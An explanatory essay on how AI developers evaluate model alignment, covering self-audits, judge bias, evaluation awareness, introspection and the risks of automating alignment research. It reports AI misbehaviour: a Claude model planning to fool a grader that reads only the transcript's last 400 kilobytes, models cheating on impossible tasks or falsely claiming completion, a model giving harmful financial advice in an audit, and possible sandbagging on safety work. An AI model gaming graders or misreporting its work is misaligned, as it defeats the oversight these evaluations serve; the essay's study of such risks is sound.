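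### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its test tasks, records what it does and calculates its score. It often has faults. For example, a test might cut the model off after ten minutes and count the unfinished answer as wrong, even though the task needs fifteen. Extending the limit is a legitimate repair that also raises the score. A model that makes dozens of such repairs can affect its own results, and a busy engineer may approve them without noticing whether each one raises or lowers the score.

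Anthropic itself raised the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also warned that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was developing mitigations but did not describe them.

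Critics called the second reason circular, because a misaligned model that had tampered with the tests might also have removed the evidence. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic with publishing details that most companies would have kept private. But he argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

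The charge of circularity is fair, but it applies only to part of Anthropic's case. A review by METR (2026) lists the claims in Anthropic's longer report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. One is that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Another is that its limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's monitoring. METR also had its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, which Opus 4.6's repairs to Anthropic's software could not have altered, although this measurement concerns the model's abilities and not its goals.

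Anthropic could also reduce the risk with fairly little effort. Staff could have an older model do the debugging and rerun a sample of tests with and without the model's changes. They could also run the repaired tests on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If the tests no longer detected the misbehavior, staff would need to examine the repairs more closely.

### How an automated audit works

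Models also conduct many of the tests themselves. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, which its researchers used to check the agents' alignment fixes, works in this way:

1. The researcher supplies a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore.
2. An investigator model invents the details. It plays the user, and when the model under test uses a tool, it makes up the tool's output.
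3. The model under test, called the target, responds. The investigator can press further, or rewind the conversation and try another approach.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical transcript from a similar tool. The investigator followed a seed instruction to pose as a partner in a wealth management firm, and it invented client files and a directive to sell riskier products with higher fees. The target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then recommended that a cautious 68-year-old retiree put more than half her money into equities, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency.

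A fixed list of questions would be unlikely to uncover this, because the bad advice came after several turns and depended on the invented files. Audit scores do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, however. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute values have no meaning, since they depend heavily on which situations the seed instructions cover. Differences between models are more informative. The tools also handled complicated scenarios badly. In tests of strategic deception, the investigator often failed to set up the situation as intended and the judge lost track of the consequences, so the researchers published no scores for those tests.

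### How much of the Opus 4.8 assessment Claude did

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a larger internal audit with about 1,300 scenarios. Two investigators each worked through all of them, for a total of roughly 2,600 investigations per target. Some investigations used real software on isolated computers instead of invented tool outputs. The table shows how Anthropic divided this audit and several other parts of the alignment assessment between Claude models and people.

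| Part of the assessment | What Claude models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training | Opus 4.7 summarised and rated several hundred thousand transcripts | Read summaries and related transcripts |
| Internal audit | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards investigated, and a judge scored | Wrote most of the scenarios |
| Adherence to Claude's constitution, the document describing its intended values | Opus 4.7 scored about 1,000 conversations | Chose the 40 areas to test |
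| Signs of deliberate underperformance | Mythos Preview graded 780 transcripts | Reviewed the five with the most suspicious scores |
| Review of the draft assessment | Mythos Preview compared it with internal discussions | Published the review and responded to it |

Anthropic says the whole assessment drew on more than a hundred hours of expert time and that experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Spending five minutes on each of the Opus 4.8 audit's 2,600 investigations would have taken about 217 hours. People therefore had to rely on models to choose much of what they read.

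When Mythos Preview reviewed the draft with unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal messages, it found its own review of the previous system card and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid such material. In its new review, Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no test checked specifically for gaming of the training process, and Anthropic agreed. The criticism was useful, but Mythos Preview was checking whether the draft matched what staff believed, so it could easily have missed a mistake that all the staff had made.

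Critics of the assessment think the Claude models' errors may be correlated. For example, if Anthropic's training had led them all to treat vague answers as honest, a Claude judge would rate an evasive Claude target highly for honesty. Anthropic found that its two investigators generally agreed and that switching between them never reversed a significant difference between models. Since both investigators were Claude models, these findings are weak evidence against a shared assumption.

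The criticism matters less when Anthropic compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, because the judge's leniency cancels out if it is equal for all Claude models. Such leniency would still affect comparisons between Claude and other companies' models, as well as Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk is low.

Anthropic used results from Petri to compare its models with those of other companies. Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit that now maintains Petri, ran the tests with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were the investigators, and both judged the transcripts along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 scored best of any publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures. This is the card's best answer to the criticism, though the test used only 346 scenarios and no real tools.

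The card also shows only the average of the three judges' scores. If the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.6 points too favourably and the other two judges were fair, the average would still be 0.2 points too favourable. Anthropic could settle this by publishing each judge's scores separately.

### Measuring self-preference

To measure self-preference, researchers need to know how good the judge's own answers are. If a judge picks its own answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and people who don't know who wrote the answers pick it in 50, the excess is 10 points:

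self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which blinded people pick it

If the people also picked the judge's answer 60 times, the excess would be zero, because the judge would have written better answers. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about as large as a 10-point excess.

In the founding experiment, from 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those of other models and people. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and those that were better at recognising them preferred them more strongly. Training a model to recognise its own writing also made it prefer that writing more. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

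Later researchers tried harder to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgement of an answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. This removes the advantage a strong model gets from writing good answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identified a subtler problem that this leaves. Researchers usually look for bias where the judge's own answer was worse. The judge tends to find these questions difficult, so it may be guessing. A judge that guesses will pick its own worse answer half the time, which looks like a large bias.

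Roytburg and colleagues addressed this by repeating each comparison with the judge's answer replaced by another model's equally unsuccessful answer. The judge then had no answer of its own to prefer, so only the extra votes its own answer received over the replacement count as self-preference. The table shows the results for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. Size is in billions of parameters, or weights.

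| Size of judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model is the most biased by the older measure, but the new comparison nearly reverses the order. The smallest model was probably guessing. The largest made fewer mistakes overall but favoured its own answers when it did make them. If this pattern continued in larger models, it would be a concern for audits that rely on the most capable judges, but the models in the study were much smaller than today's leading ones. Three other language models produced the quality labels for these tasks, so the labels may contain errors.

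In the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. This result is safer to quote than the paper's 89.6% figure, which is described inconsistently. The introduction gives it as the average share of measured self-preference that is due to the judges' uncertainty, while the abstract gives it as the share of self-preference in the findings that remained significant. Some models do show self-preference, but the earlier studies often exaggerated it.

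### Preference for relatives

In a system card, the judge is more often another model from the target's family than the target itself. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much models prefer answers from their own family. They used two sizes of model from each of four families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. No model judged its own answers. Each family judged every pairing of answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements.

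The obvious measure of a judge's bias toward its own family compares how often it supports that family's answers with how often it supports other families' answers. Qwen judges supported Qwen's answers 62% of the time and other families' answers 46% of the time, an apparent bias of 16 percentage points. Yi judges showed almost no bias. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this measure overstated Qwen's bias and hid Yi's.

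Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. A win counts as full support and a tie as half. The excess is calculated from unrounded figures.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
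| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Models from all four families favoured their relatives, by an average of 6.7 points. To check whether an unmeasured difference in quality could explain this, the researchers had people label some of the pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. Adding these labels to the analysis did not reduce the effect. But the two people whose labels the researchers kept agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs, so the labels could have missed small differences.

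Familiar style may explain much of the preference. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each word or part of a word about twice the probability they gave to other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since predictable text may differ in other ways. But if familiarity is the cause, hiding which model wrote each text won't solve the problem.

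Labels can bias a judge even when writing style gives it no clues. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed those clues by having models judge selections instead of written answers. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, the usual self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Together, the two studies suggest that a judge can favour models of its own family both because of who it thinks wrote something and because the writing is familiar.

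Anthropic's own test of Opus 4.8 measured only whether its scores depend on which model is named as the author. Researchers gave it transcripts from a smaller Claude model and told it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 gave about the same scores under either label. Opus 4.7 was slightly more lenient towards work labelled as Claude's, by up to 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

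Anthropic cites this test as a reason to think that bias contributed little to Opus 4.8's high scores for following its constitution. But Opus 4.7, the model with the measurable bias, gave those scores. The bias was small, so Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. To test it properly, researchers would also need to have Claude judge unlabelled transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models, and compare its judgments with independent human ratings.

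### Which remedies work

Hiding the author's identity is easy and removes the effect of labels. Presenting answers in both orders is also worthwhile, since judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order changed. Averaging the two verdicts prevents an answer from winning just because it came first, but it also turns many comparisons into ties, which can hide real biases and differences in quality.

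Using judges from several developers helps because they are less likely to favour the same models. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that represented each model family equally with other panels, and found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes. The models in a balanced panel can still share assumptions they learned from similar text. Letting a judge reason before it answers seems less effective, and Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that this reduces self-preference.

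The best way to find an error that all the models share is to compare their ratings with human ratings. In Awuni and colleagues' study, when both people agreed on an answer, the panel of models matched it 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common human answer. Human ratings are expensive and imperfect, but people are less likely to make the mistakes that a model family shares. Researchers can use a small random sample of human ratings to correct the models' average scores, as with Anthropic's usage data.

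Developers can also test each other's models. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested four OpenAI models alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They reported that OpenAI's o3 was often as well behaved as the best public Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy.

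Claude was both the investigator and the judge in Anthropic's main audit, although the judge did not see the models' names unless a model identified itself. The good results for o3 are evidence that the judge did not always favour Claude. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using the software's tools in about 6% of transcripts. But Anthropic had also designed some scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, which could have favoured OpenAI's models.

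The exercise therefore gave each company results it had not produced itself, but the test was not neutral. Because such exchanges take a lot of coordination, Bowman and colleagues expect them to remain a small part of their work. They suggest releasing the test materials so that anyone can use them. The later Petri tests of Opus 4.8 were more independent, because outside organisations ran them and two of the three judges came from Anthropic's competitors.

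### Models that recognise a test

An independent judge can't correct for a target that behaves unusually well during a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be in a test. To measure it in Opus 4.8, Anthropic's staff asked the model at the end of audit conversations and real ones how likely it was that the conversation was artificial. The model easily told the fully simulated conversations from 89 real work sessions, but had more trouble when the audit continued a real session on a working computer. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real tasks from artificial copies with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

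Anthropic calls the result for simulated conversations concerning, because such conversations are its best tool for predicting the model's behaviour in many high-stakes situations. Anthropic suspects that text written by a language model contains subtle clues to its origin. If so, using Claude as the investigator could make the problem worse, since Awuni and colleagues found that models can predict text from their own family more easily. Researchers could check this by comparing how often Claude recognises tests written by Claude, by GPT-5.5 and by people.

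Anthropic also tested whether this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Its researchers compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on two prompts. One described the assistant as undergoing testing, and the other described it as having a conversation. They then suppressed this difference in the activations while Opus 4.8 went through 200 audit scenarios, and did the same with two related differences. The model talked less about being tested and misbehaved moderately more often. It was more likely to cooperate with harmful requests, deceive users and leave out important facts.

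As a control, the researchers suppressed patterns in the model that were unrelated to testing, such as the one distinguishing a train arriving from a train leaving. The model's behaviour also got worse, but not by as much. One control reduced the model's talk of testing about as much as the real interventions did. Suppressing any of these patterns made the model's output worse in general, so part of the rise in misbehaviour may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its awareness of the test.

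Anthropic had found a similar, modest effect in Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that models' awareness of being tested was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less. Until researchers can rule out an effect, it makes sense to treat an audit score as a slightly favourable estimate of how a model behaves outside the audit.

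Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the relevant thoughts appear there. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Anthropic also used an experimental tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In around 5% of the sampled episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was representing a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned. In about 0.5%, it found signs that the model was adapting its work to exploit a grader. A Claude-based classifier interpreted the descriptions, and Anthropic does not trust the exact rates, but the results suggest that written reasoning leaves out some relevant thoughts.

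Models also occasionally try to trick their graders. During internal use, a grader model repeatedly told Opus 4.8 to keep working because some tests had failed. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and found that the grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures outside that range. A grader from another company with the same limit would have been just as vulnerable. A simple program that counted failed tests would have been harder to fool.

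### Models as witnesses about themselves

System cards also include what models report about themselves, such as whether they are content or agree with their developer's rules. Fluency is not good evidence that these reports are accurate, because models learn from large amounts of text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings. To check the reports, researchers need cases in which they already know something about the model's internal state and can compare the report with it.

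Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, created such cases for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first recorded the pattern of activations that accompanies a concept, such as writing in capital letters. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an inserted thought and name the concept, with no clues to either in the text of the conversation.

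Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It rarely reported a thought when Lindsey had inserted none. It missed the pattern when he added it too weakly and gave confused answers when he added it too strongly. The experiment is good evidence that a model's report can sometimes depend on its internal state. It doesn't show that models are conscious, or that they can report on states that arise naturally.

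If a model often fails to report an internal state, the lack of a report is only weak evidence that the state is absent. Suppose an unusual state is present in 10% of conversations, and the model reports it 20% of the time when it is present and 1% of the time when it is absent. In 1,000 conversations, there would be 20 true reports and 9 false ones, so about 69% of the reports would be correct. But the state would also be present in 80 of the 971 conversations without a report, so the lack of a report would lower its probability only from 10% to about 8%. If a model reports no hidden goals, researchers should be similarly cautious about treating this as evidence that it has none.

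*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), by Ely Hahami and colleagues, found that such reports depend on how researchers ask for them. The researchers repeated Lindsey's experiment with a small Llama model, which also named the inserted concept about 20% of the time, so the ability doesn't seem to require a leading model. However, its performance collapsed when they offered several possible concepts to choose from or reworded the question about whether they had inserted one. The model was much better at judging how strongly a concept had been inserted, with up to 70% accuracy on a four-point scale, where guessing would give 25%. It may therefore have had usable information about a concept's strength without being able to identify the concept reliably.

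The system card for Opus 4.8 gives an example of a model's report omitting relevant information. Researchers asked the model to describe an image they had not attached, and it invented a description. Its written reasoning never mentioned the missing image, although an activation pattern that Anthropic associates with missing attachments was active. Someone who asked the model only for its own account would not have learned about that activation pattern.

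The same card includes an assessment of Claude's welfare, meaning how well things are going for the model if it has interests that matter morally. Based partly on interviews, Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as broadly content and the most consistent model it has tested. The model generally endorsed its constitution but had reservations about the section on accepting human correction. Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's moral status and acknowledges that it is assuming expressions of frustration mean what they would in a person.

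Consistent answers are useful because researchers would learn very little from a model that gave a different answer each time. But training can also make an inaccurate answer consistent. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, so Claude's endorsement of the document may reflect successful training rather than independent judgement. Claude's reservations are slightly more interesting because they go against the document, although Claude could have learned them from public criticism of AI companies.

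Self-reports about behaviour are much easier to check than reports of contentment, because researchers can ask a model what it would do if a user told it to hide a safety problem, and then put it in that situation. One of Anthropic's audit measures compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were more consistent on it than earlier models. A Claude judge gave the scores, but people could verify a sample by comparing the stated intention with the action. Anthropic compares reports of contentment with patterns in the model's activations that resemble emotions, but researchers still don't know whether those patterns involve any feeling.

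## Why AI safety research can mislead without sabotage

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine audit scores, self-reports and other evidence into one judgement about whether the model is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could be catastrophically wrong if AI agents did much of the research behind it, even if no agent was trying to undermine the work.

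Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which researchers use today's agents to help align slightly more capable ones, conclude that the new agents are safe, and then put those agents to work on the next generation. People hand over more of the research each time. In the failure they describe, the research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody has noticed, and the developer releases a dangerous model in good faith. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next model. A model that deliberately held back on safety research would make matters worse. Redwood Research notes OpenAI's disclosure that Astra consistently does worse on safety tasks than on tasks that advance AI capabilities, though this could have innocent causes.

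### From experiments to a safety assessment

The argument starts with the overall safety assessment a developer needs, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a long formal document or one person's opinion. To justify a release, the estimate has to be both low and calibrated. If a developer gave 100 models a 1% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming.

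Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable model would do serious harm if it had a real chance, because they would have to give it that chance. They rely instead on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide what the proxies show, such as how many lies a detector would catch in a large model that had learned to lie by itself, if it catches 95% of lies in a small model trained to lie.

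Someone also has to combine the results, and the errors in different results may be correlated. For example, two experiments that use the same lie detector will both mislead if the detector is faulty.

Bowkis and colleagues think people are consistently bad at judging both matters, which makes these hard-to-supervise tasks. People can do some other tasks well without clear criteria. For example, they can reliably recognise a picture of a bus, though few could define exactly what makes it one. Judging what a body of research implies is much harder. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

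Physics recovered from this mistake because physicists could keep testing their ideas. The last premise is that alignment researchers can't safely do the same with the most important question. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) explains the difference with an AI system that trades shares. Its developers could test it with pretend money and then with real money. If it lost some, they could learn from the loss and try again. They couldn't do this with a misaligned superintelligence, because releasing it would cause a catastrophe that left no chance to correct the training. Griffin's note isn't independent support for the argument, since he works at the same institute and contributed substantially to the paper.

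### Why an AI system's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI system's mistakes may be harder for people to catch.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 arithmetic errors and 100 mistakes in choosing what to compare. If reviewers catch 90% of the arithmetic errors and 10% of the bad comparisons, and training removes whatever they catch, 90 of the remaining 100 mistakes will be bad comparisons. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers will miss most of them.

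Agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and leaves it where the model under test can see it, which reveals what the test is for. A reviewer who checked only the questions and the scoring would miss the mistake.

Agents that share training data and weights may make the same mistakes. If they all learned in training to trust one kind of honesty test, a second agent will probably approve the first agent's use of it. The damage could spread further once agents invent their own measures of success. People devised the performance gap recovered, the score used in Anthropic's first alignment experiment. If an agent devised a flawed replacement, every later study aimed at raising the new score would have the same flaw.

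Agents can produce far more research than people can, which adds to the difficulty. An assessment based on 20 papers contains 190 pairs of papers that might share a hidden assumption, while one based on 2,000 papers contains almost two million.

Finally, a solution for very capable systems may depend on an argument that no person can follow. An agent might report that a pattern across billions of activations separates honest models from scheming ones, but be unable to explain it in terms people understand. People could check whether the method had worked on past models, but they couldn't evaluate the reason for expecting it to work on the next one.

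### How much ten results are worth

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk that the model is scheming looks low. But if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, the real risk could be much higher.

The paper contains no formula for this, but a standard one from statistics illustrates the problem. Suppose k results are equally reliable, each with error variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is:

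σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent results has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would be as informative as the k correlated ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For ten results with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Number of results | Effective number, r = 0 | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.5 |
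|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so if r is 0.5, a company would gain very little by having its agents write another 990 papers. This number also depends heavily on r, which nobody knows. A developer who assumed a correlation of 0.1 when it was 0.5 would overestimate the effective number of ten results by a factor of about three.

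A second invented example shows how this could affect a safety assessment. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming. Each of ten studies always clears an honest model but also clears a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is wrong, in which case all ten studies would clear any model. After the same ten results, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and further studies based on that assumption could hardly reduce it.

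Real research is more complicated than either calculation. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and that correlations can change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once. A developer could base the assessment on a few key papers to keep the correlations manageable, but if an agent chose them, the developer would be trusting the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

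### How strong the premises are

The premise about proxies is the hardest to dispute, since even optimists accept that nobody can safely run the decisive test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people often predict behaviour they haven't tested. Before handing Bob a butcher's knife, someone who knows him well can be sure that he won't stab them. The comparison is fair, but people have long experience of what others do with knives and none of models more capable than themselves.

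There is some evidence that people misjudge research in consistent ways. Reviewers in the experiments by Si and colleagues overrated AI-written ideas until other researchers tried them out. The disagreements between conference committees are weaker evidence, because they could be random.

Automated research does produce errors that look like good results. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes "silent errors", in which a simulation finishes normally and produces plausible data, but a misused option has made the data physically meaningless. People can find such an error only by inspecting the script. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples.

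These examples don't show that AI errors are harder to find than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and the human experts who reviewed the two papers by Claude agents found serious flaws in both. Researchers could compare the two kinds of error by planting similar flaws in human and AI research and counting how many flaws reviewers miss in each. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes part of this test, giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning them. Its author has not run the test and thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

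Some of the five reasons have more support than others. Models' preference for answers from their own family is evidence that related models share some biases, but how strongly those biases correlate in research is unknown. The example of the badly named file is hypothetical. The claim that AI will produce arguments no person can follow is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

Researchers disagree most about whether they will be able to correct their mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models improve gradually and that no single model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so developers can learn from many failures. If he is right, an overconfident assessment might lead to an incident that a company could contain. Bowkis and colleagues' conclusion holds only if, in at least one step, such a mistake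 does too much damage to repair.

### Whether human research has the same problem

Much of the argument also applies to human researchers, who use proxies, share assumptions, combine evidence badly and can't safely test a superintelligence either. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this but claim that automation makes the problem worse. There is less evidence for this comparison than for the general warning.

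The best reason to accept the comparison comes from Pfau's comment on *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Pfau argues that science relies on different groups catching one another's mistakes, and that it would lose much of this protection if one model, or a few closely related models, did most of the research. By the same reasoning, a small group of human researchers with the same training and employer would be a poor check on one another.

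Carlsmith adds that people usually know something about how a colleague works. A manager who believes an employee is honest can focus on innocent mistakes, but she has less evidence about whether an AI system is trying to do good research or only to please her. He still favours automating alignment research, because if AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable models while humans, who are slow and scarce, do all the safety work, he thinks they will probably run out of time, even if their research is more reliable.

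### Research on AI's effects on society

Most of the premises also apply when AI systems study society. Claude's estimate of the time a task would take without AI is a proxy, and studies that use it will share its errors. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, as Carlsmith notes, so they may take years to discover that they have misunderstood how AI affects jobs.

More studies won't necessarily expose a shared error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes this problem in databases of scientific measurements. If a random slip makes one paper's value wrong, the correct values in other papers outnumber it. But if every paper that uses a certain unit is misread in the same way, the wrong values can become the majority. In that case, statistics alone can't separate the error from the truth, so researchers need to know where the values came from or check them against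 the laws of physics.

For research on jobs, payroll and tax records could provide the outside check. If Claude exaggerated its effect on accountants' work, economists could eventually compare its estimates with accountants' actual pay and hours. They would struggle to separate AI's effect from that of a recession, but they could publish a correction and try again. The premise about dangerous feedback therefore mostly doesn't hold here. One exception is a government that closes a training programme because of a bad forecast, since it could reopen the programme later but couldn't restore the years people had lost.

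### Beginning with measurable problems

In reply, Leike proposes starting with the parts of alignment that researchers can measure. He accepts that automated alignment research is itself hard to supervise, but points out that agents can already work to improve audit results or the performance gap recovered. Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures followed this approach. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, warn that the study's results may not carry over to open-ended research.

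Leike also thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence. He expects them to be able to read and understand the model's work because it would be working at a human level in their own field. Carlsmith similarly proposes that agents first do research that people can check by experiment or mathematics, then use it to find better ways of checking the rest.

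Both essays appeared before the paper, so neither is a direct reply to it. In a comment on Leike's essay, Pfau objects that researchers can't neatly separate the measurable parts of the work from the rest. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. The code may pass every test even if the agent has left out the one graph that would have changed the researchers' minds. People can't realistically double-check every such decision.

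Leike suggests having models replicate important results many times. This would help with chance errors, but less with errors that the models share. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a test in which models check whether a formal version of some mathematics means the same as the original. When the researchers removed context needed to settle the question, GPT-6 Astra usually supplied its own assumption. In 52 of 85 cases, it gave a definite verdict every time they asked, although it had correctly judged the versions with full context. Its consistency in these cases was not a sign of accuracy.

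### Training on easier tasks

Another reply is that agents could learn skills on tasks people can grade and apply them to tasks people can't. Carlsmith gives an example from physics. If people can grade problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. A good result is some evidence that the model will also cope with the third.

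Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this evidence would be strong enough. Suppose researchers want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. But if a dishonest model can pass those tests, the agent will become very good at predicting something other than honesty. Researchers can't measure how well the agent's skill transfers to designing experiments, because that would require grading its experiments, which is the task they need help with.

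Models already do well at some tasks that lack clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and so can train models on it directly. They think researchers need either a detailed theory of how skills transfer or a better way to evaluate hard-to-judge tasks.

### Helping people judge difficult research

Research on better ways to judge such work is called scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. One method breaks a difficult question into parts that people can answer. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right.

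Debate has some experimental support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When people questioned a single model, many of their mistakes arose because it had obscured the relevant evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though he thinks many techniques will break down once models are far more capable than people.

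Bowkis and colleagues have two doubts about breaking the problem into smaller questions. Some of those questions will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. The approach also helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a large team of typical online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided it into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it.

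Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that people can reliably put the answers back together. Suppose people know that each of five safety checks has a 5% chance of missing a scheming model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five checks miss it is about 1 in 3 million. If the checks always fail together, it is 1 in 20. People could judge every check correctly and still not know which figure to believe. According to the paper, existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to handle this.

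Leike concedes that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard-to-supervise tasks despite devoting much of its scalable oversight research to them in 2025. The team's best guess is that the tasks for which it had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve.

An AI assistant can also reach the right verdict without finding every defect. In the mathematics test, GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93%, but it found every defect in only 34% of the faulty items. A researcher who corrected only the defects it listed would often have left others in place.

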